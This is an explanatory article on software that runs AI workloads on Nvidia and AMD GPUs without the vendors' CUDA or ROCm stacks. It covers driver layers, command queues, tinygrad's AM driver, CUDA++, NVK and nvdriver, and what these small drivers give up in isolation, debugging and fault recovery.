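# Independent drivers and compilers that run GPUs without the vendor's software

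## What software lies between an AI program and a GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. GPUs were first built to draw images, but most large AI models now train and run on them because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which divide well into parallel pieces. Nvidia sells most of these chips, and AMD is its main competitor. A Python program can operate a GPU only through a series of compilers, libraries and drivers. Each turns the requests it receives into more specific ones, and the last produces a list of commands for the hardware.

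The company that made the chip usually supplies nearly all of this software. The vendor stack is everything that company provides for running programs on its chips, from the libraries down to the code inside the GPU. Nvidia's is called CUDA and AMD's is called ROCm. Outsiders have written substitutes for many of the parts. An independent stack is software that replaces one or more layers of the vendor stack. Hardly any project replaces all of them, so a claim that a program runs "without CUDA" is unclear unless it specifies which layers were replaced.

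### The layers from top to bottom

The top layer is the framework, such as PyTorch, in which a researcher describes a model as operations on arrays of numbers. Each operation needs a GPU kernel, a program that runs on the GPU itself and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Some GPU kernels come from a compiler, which translates source code into the chip's machine code. Others come from a mathematics library, where the vendor's engineers have already written and tuned them. The best-known libraries are Nvidia's cuBLAS, for matrix arithmetic, and cuDNN, for neural networks. When a job spans several GPUs, a communication library (NCCL at Nvidia, RCCL at AMD) moves data among them. It also performs collective operations, such as summing the gradients computed on many GPUs so that each receives the total.

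The driver comes next, and it has two parts. The user-mode driver, which in Nvidia's case is libcuda, is a library that runs inside the application's process and prepares work for the GPU. The kernel driver is part of the operating system and controls access to the chip. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) explains that Nvidia's user-mode driver handles most requests itself and forwards to the kernel driver only those that need the operating system's privileges.

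Firmware sits between the drivers and the silicon. It is vendor code that runs on small processors inside the GPU, and it usually carries a cryptographic signature. In recent Nvidia chips, the main one of these processors is the GPU System Processor (GSP), whose firmware initialises and manages the rest of the chip. AMD divides the work differently. According to the Linux kernel documentation, its GPUs have a command processor that consists mainly of several microcontrollers. One of these controls the compute queues, and the firmware on them provides the interface that the driver uses. Another piece of AMD firmware, the Micro Engine Scheduler (MES), assigns queues to hardware.

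### One matrix multiplication on its way down

Suppose a PyTorch program multiplies two square matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products, C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj, and computing all the entries takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. At two bytes per number, each matrix takes up 32 mebibytes (MiB) of memory.

The machine code for a matrix multiplication usually exists before the program starts. PyTorch normally hands the multiplication to cuBLAS, a library that Nvidia compiles before shipping it. A programmer who writes a GPU kernel in CUDA C++ can also compile it in advance, using Nvidia's tool nvcc. This tool splits the source into a part for the ordinary processor (the CPU) and a part for the GPU. According to Nvidia, the GPU compiler turns the second part into PTX, which an assembler called ptxas then converts into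 SASS, the GPU's machine code.

PTX, Nvidia's documented intermediate language, is an assembly language for an idealised GPU, and no actual chip executes it. SASS is the machine code for a particular generation of chips, and Nvidia does not publish its encoding. Compiling PTX to SASS removes much of a program's structure, according to *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool to recover it. PTX records whether a value is an integer or a floating-point number, while SASS puts all values into one set of untyped registers. One matrix instruction on Nvidia's Hopper chips names four registers but accesses 164.

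Next the program needs memory on the GPU, 96 MiB for A, B and the result. The user-mode driver requests it with an ioctl, a system call for sending requests to a kernel driver. The kernel driver reserves the space and sets up the page tables that map the program's addresses to physical memory. A and B are then copied from the computer's main memory to the GPU. On the Nvidia A40 that Yan and colleagues tested, a dedicated copy engine moved 32 MiB, the size of one of these matrices, in about 1.4 milliseconds. For copies below 24 KiB, the driver instead put the data directly in the command stream.

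The program also needs a command queue, a region of memory where software places work for the GPU to fetch. On Nvidia hardware the queue belongs to a channel, which the user-mode driver obtains through the kernel driver. *VUDA* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel driver then assigns the channel to a group of channels that share time slices, and adds the group to a list that the GPU's scheduler works from. These steps happen once, at the start.

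After that, the program can submit work without going through the operating system. The kernel driver can map some of the GPU's registers and memory, over the PCI Express bus, to addresses in the program's process, so a write to one of those addresses goes straight to the GPU.

The launch of the multiplication then runs as follows:

1. The user-mode driver fills in a launch record, which Nvidia's engineers call a QMD. It contains, among other things, the address of the machine code, the number of threads and the location of the arguments.
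2. It writes commands that refer to this record into a buffer, the pushbuffer. Each command consists of a "method", roughly a numbered function of the hardware, and some data, as Mesa's *Hardware docs* set out.
3. It adds an entry to a ring-shaped queue, the GPFIFO. The entry is 64 bits long and gives the address and length of the new stretch of pushbuffer.
4. It advances a counter that marks the end of the queue and writes the channel's number to a register known as the doorbell.

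The doorbell write notifies the GPU. A unit on the chip fetches the queue entry, follows it to the pushbuffer, reads the commands and dispatches them to the compute engine. If the GPU kernel divides the result into tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, there are 1,024 tiles, and the hardware distributes the corresponding blocks of threads among its streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic. When the work is finished, the GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed place in memory, and a program waiting for the result checks that place for the value. AMD's GPUs work in broadly the same way, with a queue, a launch packet and a doorbell.

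Yan and colleagues could watch this sequence only because part of Nvidia's driver is open. The closed libcuda must use the open kernel driver to map the doorbell into its process, so the researchers altered that driver to set a hardware watchpoint on the doorbell's address. Every time libcuda rang the doorbell, the process stopped and they copied out the commands. They recorded memory copies and chains of very simple GPU kernels, which go through the same queues as matrix multiplications.

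Their measurements also indicate how much the user-mode driver matters. With CUDA 11.8, launching a prepared chain of 2,000 small GPU kernels took 209 microseconds of CPU time and 45,476 bytes of commands. With CUDA 13.0, on the same GPU, it took 5.9 microseconds and 2,216 bytes. Anyone who replaces libcuda therefore has to do a good deal of performance engineering as well as get the commands right.

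### Which layers are open

Few layers of Nvidia's software are open. libcuda is closed, and Nvidia's documentation for nvcc describes the company's GPU compilers and assembler as proprietary. Zhao and colleagues note that cuBLAS and cuDNN ship as compiled SASS without source code. They say the same of NCCL, but Nvidia publishes NCCL's source.

The kernel driver is the main exception, because Nvidia released an open-source version of it in May 2022 under the GPL and MIT licences. Two years later, Nvidia made that version the default for newer GPUs. Grace Hopper and Blackwell systems work only with the open version, while Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs still need the closed one. The user-space components above the driver are the same whichever version a machine uses.

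The release also did not expose everything that a kernel driver used to do. In a talk reported by Corbet (2023), Dave Airlie, who maintains Linux's graphics subsystem, described how Nvidia had added the GSP to its chips and moved much of the drivers' work into its firmware. In 2022, the blog threedots.ovh found that the closed kernel driver's main binary was 44 MB, its counterpart in the open driver was 6.3 MB, and the GSP firmware was 39 MB. The comparison is rough because the closed binary also contains firmware for other processors, but it suggests that a large part of the code went into the firmware, where it remains closed, and that Nvidia could open the rest while giving up little.

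AMD has opened far more of its software. Its kernel driver, amdgpu, is part of Linux, and the ROCm compiler, the main math libraries, RCCL and the user-mode runtime all have public source code, though the firmware is closed. AMD also publishes manuals for its GPUs' instruction sets. The public code is not always well explained. Volunteers maintain an Unofficial Amdgpu Documentation, where they list the compute driver's ioctls and warn that the driver has no clear system for reporting errors.

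### What each project replaces

The table compares six projects across the eight layers. "Keeps" means the project relies on the existing layer, and a dash marks a layer outside the project's main concern.

| Project | Framework | Compiler | Mathematics library | Communication library | User-mode driver | Kernel driver | Firmware | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tinygrad | Replaces | Replaces in part | Replaces | Replaces | Replaces | Can replace | Keeps, but bypasses AMD's MES | Nvidia, AMD and others |
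| CUDA++ | – | Replaces | Replaces | – | Replaces | Keeps | Keeps | Nvidia GB10 |
| NVK with Nova | – | Replaces | – | – | Replaces | Replaces | Keeps | Nvidia |
| nvdriver | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Replaces | Keeps | Nvidia |
| ZLUDA | Keeps | Replaces ptxas | Replaces Nvidia's, keeps AMD's | – | Replaces Nvidia's, keeps AMD's | Keeps AMD's | Keeps AMD's | AMD |
| SCALE | Keeps | Replaces | Replaces Nvidia's, keeps AMD's | – | Replaces Nvidia's, keeps AMD's | Keeps AMD's | Keeps AMD's | Mainly AMD |

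tinygrad is a small AI framework that generates its own GPU kernels and then passes them to a compiler, which may be the vendor's. How much else it replaces depends on the settings. tinygrad's *Runtimes* lists "CUDA" and "NV" as separate ways to use an Nvidia GPU, the first through Nvidia's user-mode driver and the second through tinygrad's. On recent AMD consumer cards it can do without the kernel driver as well: tinygrad's *AM Driver* instructs the user to unload amdgpu first.

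One engineer built CUDA++ by directing AI coding agents. Stapleton (2026) reports in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* serving a 35-billion-parameter model on a desktop Nvidia machine with no CUDA library loaded. The machine still used Nvidia's open kernel driver, and it still used the GSP firmware because the chip verifies the firmware's signature.

NVK is a driver in Mesa, the project that holds most of Linux's user-mode graphics drivers. It implements Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics and computation, so unmodified CUDA programs do not run on it. Nova is a kernel driver still in development. The Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* describes it as the successor to Nouveau, the older community driver, on GPUs with a GSP.

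nvdriver takes almost the opposite approach to CUDA++. It replaces the kernel driver and leaves libcuda and everything above it in place. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?* found at the start of December 2026 that only one model of GPU, the Tesla V100, had passed the project's own hardware checks.

ZLUDA and SCALE both let CUDA programs run on AMD hardware. ZLUDA replaces libcuda and translates the PTX inside an already compiled program. SCALE instead compiles the CUDA source code for AMD's chips.

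### Why people write this software

The most obvious reason to write independent drivers and compilers is portability. ZLUDA and SCALE are meant to run programs written for one maker's chips on another's, and tinygrad's TinyGPU lets people attach AMD and Nvidia GPUs to a Mac over a USB4 or Thunderbolt cable.

Others want to find out why something is slow or broken. In Yan and colleagues' tests, Nvidia's profiling tool reported 468 nanoseconds for an eight-byte copy, but the hardware took only 24 of those. A programmer who sees only the total can't tell where the time went. In 2024 fxkamd, who described themselves as a long-time architect of AMD's compute driver, joined an effort to find faults in tinygrad's AMD support while others examined the firmware and drivers. Easier maintenance can be reason enough to write a new driver. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, Nova's developers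 wanted something simpler than Nouveau, which its developers had built up by reverse engineering since about 2009.

Outsiders can also audit open code. Stapleton released the CUDA++ toolchain with its test records so that others can repeat the tests. A buyer whose programs run on several makers' chips also depends less on any one supplier and is better able to bargain over price.

Most of these projects do not state evading rules as an aim. nvdriver comes closest. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) reports that the project's goal is to remove restrictions that Nvidia imposes through software, including limits on direct transfers between consumer GPUs, on simultaneous video encoding and on sharing one GPU among virtual machines. Nvidia uses these commercial limits to separate its cheaper products from its more expensive ones.

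## How do tinygrad and similar projects run a GPU without CUDA or ROCm?

An independent driver can replace only the vendor's user-mode driver, or the kernel driver as well. In the first case, the application's process prepares its own commands for the GPU but still sends ioctls to the vendor's kernel driver to obtain memory and command queues. In the second, the user unloads the vendor's kernel module, and an ordinary program controls the GPU over the PCI Express bus.

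tinygrad works at both depths. On Linux its NV and AMD backends (a backend is the part of a framework that handles one kind of device) can go through Nvidia's and AMD's kernel drivers. Its AM driver controls recent AMD cards without amdgpu, and its TinyGPU app extends the approach to Macs, for which neither vendor supplies a driver for these cards. Keeping the kernel driver saves a great deal of work. By the time the independent software opens the device, the vendor's code has already started the chip and loaded its firmware.

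### Replacing libcuda

An ordinary CUDA program runs a GPU by calling the CUDA library. The NV backend in tinygrad skips that library, so it has to carry out each step itself with ioctls and direct writes to the command queue. Adventures with TinyGrad's *CUDA Runtime library*, a tutorial on tinygrad's internals, shows these steps by making the library calls one at a time from Python to compute y = αx + y for 128 numbers on a laptop's RTX 3080. The program initialises the library, picks a GPU and creates a context, which is the object that holds the program's resources on that GPU. It then allocates memory for x and y, copies the data over, loads a file of compiled code, finds the GPU kernel in that file, launches it and copies the result back.

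The compiled file is in ELF, the format that Linux uses for ordinary programs. One section holds the machine code, and others hold facts about it, such as how many registers each thread needs (ten for this GPU kernel). To load the code, a replacement for libcuda has to read these facts, copy the code into the GPU's memory and fill in the launch record using the facts it read.

A substitute for libcuda must also write the GPU kernel's arguments at the locations the compiler chose. In the tutorial's machine code, the instructions read α at offset 0x160 of constant bank 0, a small memory region, the addresses of x and y at 0x168 and 0x170, and the number of elements at 0x178. Doubleword's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* explains that the arguments are in constant memory because every thread needs the same values and the constant cache can deliver one value to 32 threads at once. The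 same bank also holds the dimensions of the thread block, at offset 0, and the base address of the stack, at 0x28. libcuda normally writes all of this. If a substitute puts an address eight bytes from its correct position, the GPU kernel will still run, but it will read or write the wrong memory.

tinygrad was not alone in trying this. LibreCUDA, a project that appeared in 2024, also uses ioctls to Nvidia's open kernel driver, and it can load and launch compiled CUDA code without Nvidia's library.

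### One queue design for two makers' chips

The NV and AMD backends in tinygrad share a design called HCQ, for "hardware command queue". According to tinygrad's *HCQ Compatible Runtime*, each backend supplies a compute queue and a copy queue. A program can make either queue wait for a signal, write a signal, record the time or submit the operations it has collected. The compute queue can also run a GPU kernel, and the copy queue can move data. The backends differ only in the underlying code that turns these operations into Nvidia's methods or AMD's packets.

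A signal is a number at an agreed place in memory. tinygrad keeps one main signal per device, the timeline, and raises it as work finishes. If the next value on the timeline is 42, a new operation consists of three commands: wait until the signal has reached 41, run the GPU kernel, and write 42 to the signal. The GPU does the waiting, so the CPU can submit a long series of operations without checking on each one. When the program needs the result, it waits for the signal to reach 42. Each device also has a second, "shadow" timeline signal, which tinygrad uses to handle counter overflow.

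Neural networks suit this design because training repeats nearly the same sequence of operations at every step. tinygrad can build the queue for the whole sequence once, then change only the parts that vary. Some backends can also leave the finished queue where the GPU can read it directly, which avoids copying the commands into the ring buffer each time.

### Through AMD's kernel driver without ROCm

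AMD's kernel driver is open source, so anyone can look up its ioctls, but using them correctly is harder. tinygrad's developers found this in 2024, when Felix Kuehling, the AMD driver architect who posts as fxkamd, reviewed two of their backends. The older one relied on ROCr, AMD's user-mode runtime, for memory and queues. The newer one called the kernel driver directly, and most of his criticism concerned it.

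One fault involved the order in which a program writes a launch packet. AMD's packet processor can start on a packet as soon as it finds a valid header, even if the program has not yet rung the doorbell. If the program writes the header first, the GPU may act on a half-written packet. The safe way is to write the header last, after a memory barrier, an instruction that stops the CPU from reordering its writes. tinygrad's developers replied that they hadn't expected this behaviour and would add a test for it.

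Kuehling also found that the newer backend reused one completion signal for several operations, so a wait could end before the last one finished. The backend detected a full queue only after new commands had corrupted the queue. It did not align memory to suit large pages, which would make allocation and access slower. It also had no fallback if the copy engine's queues ran out, whereas ROCr copies data with a GPU kernel in that case.

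The developers accepted some of these points and disputed others. Kuehling thought they had mapped one doorbell page too few, but they replied that they already mapped both. They also said they used only one copy queue per device, so they were unlikely to run out. They didn't mind the program crashing when a queue overflowed, as long as it did not fail silently. Kuehling had expected copies between GPUs to be faster if the sending card did the copying. The developers doubted that it mattered and cited a test that reached about 28 GB/s with the receiving card doing it.

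All of this concerns one early version, which tinygrad's developers described as nowhere near ready, so it is weak evidence of the code's quality today. But it shows how much knowledge is built into AMD's own runtime beyond the list of ioctls.

Two years later, in March 2026, AMD's vice president of AI software, Anush Elangovan, copied the idea and announced a user-mode driver written entirely in Python with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *AMD VP Used Claude Code to Build a Pure-Python GPU Driver*, it calls AMD's kernel driver for queues, memory and events, builds its own launch and copy commands, and parses compiled GPU kernels. It can use several GPUs at once and supports three generations of Radeon cards (RDNA2 to RDNA4) and two generations of AMD's Instinct data-centre accelerators (CDNA2 and CDNA3). Elangovan's tests included the Instinct MI300X. The driver passed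 130 tests at the time of the announcement.

Elangovan wanted to use this driver to stress the copy engines and check whether computation and communication really overlapped. Without the rest of ROCm involved, an engineer can more easily tell whether a fault comes from the hardware and its firmware or from the libraries above them. AMD did not intend the driver to replace ROCm, and *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python* likewise describes it as a diagnostic tool that nobody would use long-term. Elangovan credited tinygrad's driver as the inspiration.

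### CUDA++ on one Nvidia machine

tinygrad's NV backend replaces libcuda but may still use Nvidia's compiler. CUDA++, which Stapleton described in October 2026, replaces both. When it runs a program there is no libcuda, cuBLAS, nvcc or PTX involved. The machine is a DGX Spark, a desktop computer built around Nvidia's GB10 chip, which combines a CPU with a GPU of the Blackwell generation.

The work had three parts. The first was a driver client of about 900 lines, which Stapleton wrote against the public headers of Nvidia's open kernel driver. It follows libcuda's sequence of creating the objects that represent the device, allocating memory, obtaining a channel and submitting work to it. The client can be this short because the kernel driver and the GSP firmware still do most of the management, and because it has to support only one chip.

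The second part was to recover the undocumented encoding of SASS from three sources:

- **Nvidia's compiler.** Stapleton wrote small probe programs, compiled them offline and studied the machine code that came out.
- **Mesa's NAK compiler.** NAK is the open compiler that serves NVK, and its source code already contains a good deal of knowledge about the instructions.
- **The chip itself.** To learn exactly how an instruction does its arithmetic, Stapleton tried one mathematical model after another until one matched every output bit for bit.

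Nvidia's compiler therefore helped in development, although the finished toolchain runs without it.

The third part was launching GPU kernels. CUDA++ builds the launch record, called the QMD, directly and puts its commands in the order that NVK uses. The project again relied on earlier open work, which may help explain how quickly it progressed. It ran its first GPU kernel on 26 September 2026 and a large language model 25 days later.

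Stapleton tested each stage on the hardware. By 2 October the chip had passed a set of numerical tests that included sums over many values, 148 GPU kernels for loading and storing data, and nine functions such as logarithms and sines. The tests covered all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible 32-bit inputs for each of the nine functions. Stapleton also ran mutation tests, in which a programmer deliberately breaks the code to see whether the tests fail, and published signed records that tie results from the chip to particular versions of the software. In one of these records, from 22 October, a GPU kernel produced 1,048,576 values, all of them correct.

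CUDA++'s own probe programs measured 115.14 TFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations per second) on the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. At that rate, multiplying the two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices from the previous section would take about 1.2 milliseconds. That rate is an upper limit, and a real program would take longer because it also has to move data. The probes read memory at 195.1 GB/s.

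For language models the second number often matters more, because a model has to read the parameters it uses from memory to produce each token, or piece of a word. Reading 35 billion parameters of one byte each at 195.1 GB/s would take 0.18 seconds, so a model that used all of them for every token could write at most five or six tokens per second for a single user. The model Stapleton served on 21 October has 35 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of them for each token. Its output was identical to that of an exact reference calculation on the CPU.

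CUDA++ is good evidence that one engineer can now replace Nvidia's user-space software for a real model, though only on a single machine with a single GPU. Encodings and launch records change between generations of Nvidia chips, so supporting a GPU from another generation would mean redoing some of the work, and a cluster would also need communication software. CUDA++ still needs Nvidia's kernel driver and GSP firmware, though Stapleton is working on a replacement for the driver. Stapleton also publishes a list of features that are still unproven.

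### Taking over an AMD card completely

The AM driver replaces amdgpu, the Linux kernel driver for AMD GPUs. According to tinygrad, AM targets RDNA3 and RDNA4 Radeon cards and runs entirely in user space, inside the same process as the AI program. After disabling amdgpu, the user starts tinygrad with AMD selected as the device.

AM may find the card in any of three states. The card may be uninitialised, amdgpu may have initialised it earlier, or a previous run of AM may have done so. What happens next depends on the state:

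1. AM checks a flag in one of the chip's scratch registers, which are spare registers that software can use for its own notes. The flag shows whether AM has already set up the card.
2. If the flag is missing, AM sets up the whole GPU, since it can't rely on anything that it finds there. Where amdgpu has been in control, AM first performs what AMD calls a mode1 reset, which reinitialises every component.
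3. If the flag is present, AM initialises only two blocks, the one that does graphics and computation and the one that copies data. The rest of the chip keeps its earlier configuration.

The shortcut in the third case makes tinygrad start faster. It works because AM puts the data for the other blocks in a separate region of the GPU's memory that later runs never overwrite. If something seems wrong, a user can set AM_RESET=1 to make AM fully reset the GPU and reload all the firmware. AM loads this firmware in place of amdgpu, but the firmware itself is still AMD's.

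AM then needs a queue. On a normal Linux system, according to the kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues*, AMD's kernel driver keeps the state of each queue in a memory buffer, and the scheduling firmware loads that state into a hardware slot when the queue's turn comes. Programs may create more queues than the hardware has slots for, in which case the firmware swaps them in and out according to their priority and the time they have used.

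AM creates one compute queue and attaches it permanently to the first hardware slot, queue 0 of pipe 0, on the microcontroller that runs compute work. It also creates and permanently attaches a single copy queue. With only one queue of each kind, there is nothing to schedule, so AM can bypass MES, the scheduling firmware over which tinygrad's developers had a public dispute with AMD.

### Where the 512 GB limit comes from

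Finally, AM has to set up the GPU's page tables. It creates one set of three-level tables, which can cover up to 512 GB of addresses, according to tinygrad. This limit follows from the page size.

A basic page holds 4,096 bytes, or 2^12, so the last 12 bits of an address give the position within the page. Each page table also fills one page. An entry takes eight bytes, so a table has 4,096 / 8 = 512 entries, and it takes 9 bits to choose one of them. With three levels of tables the address has

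3 × 9 + 12 = 39 bits,

and 2^39 bytes is 549,755,813,888 bytes, or 512 GB if one counts 2^30 bytes to the gigabyte. An entry in the top table covers 1 GB, an entry in the middle table 2 MB, and an entry in the bottom table a single page.

All the cards that AM controls share this address space. An address refers to the same memory on every card, which makes it simple for one GPU to read another's memory. The cards must also share the 512 GB, but this hardly matters for consumer cards because a Radeon RX 7900 XTX has 24 GB, so 21 of them would fit.

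Servers with AMD's Instinct accelerators can exceed the limit. An MI300X has 192 GB of memory, so two fit but three do not, and the usual server with eight of them has 1,536 GB. To keep the shared address space on such a server, a driver would need a fourth level of page tables, which would add 9 address bits, for a total of 48, and raise the limit to 256 TB. tinygrad's documentation for AM describes only the three-level layout and names no Instinct chips. Elangovan's Python driver runs on the MI300X, but it leaves the page tables to amdgpu, so it does not show whether a driver as small as AM could manage these accelerators alone.

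A shared address space does not guarantee that cards can exchange data, either. *Two AMD 7900XTX GPUs in a Tinygrad-Based Training Workstation* (2025) describes how one user installed two of these cards, at about $1,100 each, in a retired PC instead of buying a ready-made tinygrad machine for $15,000. Tinygrad's examples ran well on one card, but with two, the user had trouble with direct transfers between them over PCI Express.

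### TinyGPU on a Mac

TinyGPU needs macOS 13 or later and an AMD (RDNA3 or later) or Nvidia (Ampere or later) card. The user installs the app and, in the system settings, approves a driver extension, which is Apple's way of letting a program outside the operating system's kernel control a device. tinygrad can then start a language model on the card with one command.

Without the vendor's kernel driver, tinygrad has to start the chip itself, which on a recent Nvidia GPU includes starting the GSP. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this sequence for chips that have the security processor. The driver sends the processor a message with the location of a small loader program, its signatures and some settings. The security processor checks the loader's signature and, if it is valid, runs the loader, which loads the GSP firmware. The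 security processor then reports success or failure to the driver. An independent driver can send the same messages as Nvidia's, but it has to supply firmware that Nvidia has signed.

TinyGPU also still uses some of the vendors' software above the driver. tinygrad instructs owners of AMD cards to install comgr, AMD's library for compiling GPU code. Owners of Nvidia cards install nvcc, Nvidia's compiler, which requires Docker, a program that runs Linux software in a container. So a Mac can run a model on an Nvidia GPU without libcuda or Nvidia's kernel driver, but it still depends on Nvidia's compiler to produce the machine code. tinygrad can try several versions of each GPU kernel to find a faster one, and it saves the results so it only has to search once.

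### What the small drivers leave out

Much of the code in a vendor's driver exists to serve many programs and users at once. tinygrad's drivers can be small partly because they assume that only one program is using the GPU.

AM provides less isolation between programs than amdgpu does. amdgpu normally gives each process its own page tables, so one user's GPU kernel can't read another user's data. AM sets up a single address space, so everything that runs on the card can reach whatever AM has mapped there. The rest of the computer may have less protection too. Many machines contain an IOMMU, which confines each device to the parts of main memory that the operating system has assigned to it. tinygrad lists a system without an IOMMU as an optional requirement for AM, for direct transfers between cards and use of the copy engine. Without an IOMMU, a mistake in AM's page tables could let the GPU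 overwrite memory that belongs to another program or to Linux itself.

A person who owns the machine and runs one job on it may not mind the lack of separate address spaces, but a cloud company that rents the same GPU to several customers would need them. It would also need scheduling, because two customers can't share the chip fairly through a single compute queue. Projects that keep the vendor's kernel driver, such as CUDA++ and Elangovan's, can leave most of this protection to the vendor's code.

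Projects that bypass the vendor's software at either depth lose debugging tools. Kuehling warned that a program that bypasses ROCr can't use rocm-gdb, AMD's debugger for GPU kernels. tinygrad's developers had never used it, and suggested that they might bring back a simple backend based on AMD's usual software for when speed didn't matter. HCQ has built-in profiling based on timestamps that the GPU writes between operations, but these only show how long a GPU kernel took, not which line of it was wrong.

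Recovery from faults is also limited. If a GPU kernel never finishes, its signal never reaches the expected value, and by default tinygrad stops waiting after 30 seconds. The HCQ design has a setting for devices that can recover from an error, but each backend has to turn it on. Without recovery, the program has to restart, possibly after a full GPU reset, which wipes out the work in progress. Someone chatting with a language model loses a minute or so, but a training job has to return to the last copy of the model it saved to disk. If the job spans many GPUs, a fault in one can hold up the rest.

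## Are the open Nvidia drivers ready for compute work?

"The open Nvidia driver" can mean at least five different pieces of software, and only one, Nvidia's own open kernel modules, is ready for large-scale compute work. These modules run the same CUDA programs as the company's closed kernel driver. NVK can run compute programs written for Vulkan, but not CUDA programs. nvdriver runs CUDA programs, but its developers have tested it thoroughly on only one GPU model. Nova can't run user programs yet.

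| Software | Who maintains it | Layer | GPUs | Compute programs it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's open kernel modules | Nvidia | Kernel driver | Turing (2018) and later | CUDA, through libcuda |
| Nouveau | Community developers, including Red Hat engineers | Kernel driver, part of Linux | Most generations up to Blackwell | Vulkan, through NVK |
| Nova | Red Hat and Nvidia engineers, with others | Kernel driver, part of Linux | Turing and later | None yet |
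| NVK | Mesa developers, including Collabora engineers | User-mode driver and compiler | Kepler (2012) and later | Vulkan |
| nvdriver | QuixiAI and volunteers | Kernel driver | Tesla V100; others experimental | CUDA, through libcuda |

### Nvidia's open kernel modules

Nvidia publishes the source code of its open modules with every driver release and recommends them for all GPUs that support them. The core module, nvidia.ko, controls the GPU. Of the other four, nvidia-uvm manages memory that the GPU and CPU share, nvidia-peermem lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly, and two handle displays. Nvidia builds the open and closed versions from the same code, and a computer can use only one version at a time.

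NVIDIA announced its move to the open modules in 2024 and reported that applications ran at least as fast on them as on the closed ones. The open modules had also gained support for confidential computing, which protects a job's data from whoever operates the machine, and for heterogeneous memory management, which lets a GPU kernel access ordinary CPU memory directly.

Someone who wants to run CUDA on a recent GPU therefore loses nothing by using the open modules. LibreCUDA, CUDA++ and tinygrad also build on these modules by sending their ioctls to them.

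Nvidia distributes its open kernel modules separately from the Linux kernel's source code. Linux's graphics maintainers accept a new interface between programs and a kernel driver only if an open-source user-mode driver uses it, and libcuda does not qualify. The kernel's own drivers for Nvidia GPUs are Nouveau and Nova, and their open user-mode driver is NVK.

### From a Vulkan program to machine code

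For now NVK runs on Nouveau, which is further along than Nova. In 2026 Phoronix's *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver* noted that Nouveau already supported Hopper and Blackwell through the GSP. But Nouveau is a poor choice for compute on the generations just before Turing. Those chips accept power-management firmware only if Nvidia has signed it, and without that firmware Nouveau can't raise the clock above the low speed the card starts at. On newer GPUs the GSP firmware manages the clocks.

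NVK contains its own compiler, NAK. A compute program goes through it as follows:

1. The programmer writes a GPU kernel in a language such as GLSL, and a compiler turns it into SPIR-V, a portable intermediate language. The application ships with the SPIR-V.
2. NVK converts the SPIR-V into NIR, an intermediate form that many of Mesa's drivers share. General optimisations happen here, such as unrolling loops and removing calculations whose results nothing uses.
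3. NAK translates the NIR into instructions close to the GPU's own. At first it assumes an unlimited supply of registers. It then assigns the real ones, and if there are too few it moves some values out to other storage, which programmers call spilling.
4. NAK works out which instructions must wait for the results of others, adds the control code that makes them wait, and writes out the finished SASS.

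SPIR-V thus takes the place of CUDA's PTX, and NAK takes the place of ptxas, so none of Nvidia's compilers is involved. NAK has debugging settings for these stages, according to Mesa's *NVK*. A developer can print the program after each stage, shrink the register file to force spilling, or make the instructions run one at a time. If a faulty program works in that last mode, the compiler probably got a dependency wrong.

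According to Mesa, the project's main documentation is a set of header files that Nvidia publishes. These files describe the methods that software uses to set up and launch work, but the developers have had to find other ways to learn how to encode SASS.

To launch the GPU kernel, NVK fills in a launch record and a pushbuffer, much as libcuda does. libcuda then rings the doorbell itself, but NVK uses an ioctl to pass the pushbuffer to Nouveau, the kernel driver, which puts it in the queue. NVK needs at least Linux 6.6, the release in which Nouveau gained this interface. The extra call into the operating system hardly matters if a program records hundreds of launches and submits them together, but it adds more overhead if the program submits many tiny GPU kernels separately.

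### What NVK offers an AI program

NVK passes the official conformance tests for Vulkan 1.4 on Maxwell and later GPUs. In August 2025, *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* (Ekstrand, 2025) announced support for Blackwell and for the much older Kepler cards, which support only Vulkan 1.2. The same release enabled most of what Hopper needs, but few NVK developers had access to a Hopper GPU, so they had not tested it. Hopper has no consumer cards, and Ekstrand, NVK's lead developer, expected few Linux users to notice. The gap is more serious for AI, because the H100 is a Hopper GPU. Mesa also warns that support for a new generation may come as much as a year after its launch.

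Conformance does not guarantee the features that AI programs depend on, and matrix instructions are the most important of these. On an Ampere GPU, an ordinary multiply-add instruction runs in 32 threads at once and so performs 32 multiply-adds. One matrix instruction can multiply a 16 by 16 tile by a 16 by 8 tile, which takes

16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 multiply-adds.

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiply-adds. Those require about 2.1 billion ordinary instructions or 34 million matrix instructions.

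Vulkan provides matrix instructions through an optional extension called cooperative matrices, in which a group of threads jointly holds a small matrix. NVK implements this extension on recent GPUs, and NAK compiles the operations to tensor-core instructions for half-precision (16-bit) numbers and 8-bit integers.

Vulkan's support for other low-precision formats is less complete. Extensions for bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in training, and for 8-bit floating point appeared only in 2025. Both are optional, so a driver can conform to Vulkan 1.4 without them. Vulkan 1.4 itself doesn't support the 4-bit floating-point arithmetic in Blackwell's tensor cores. A program can still store a model's weights in four bits, unpack them inside the GPU kernel and calculate at half precision. This saves memory but doesn't provide the speed of 4-bit arithmetic.

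NVK can share a buffer with another process or driver on the same computer through Linux's standard mechanism, so one program can pass data to another without copying it. Spreading a model over several GPUs requires much more than buffer sharing. Nvidia's communication library for this, NCCL, is built on CUDA, so neither NCCL nor the training software that calls it can run on NVK.

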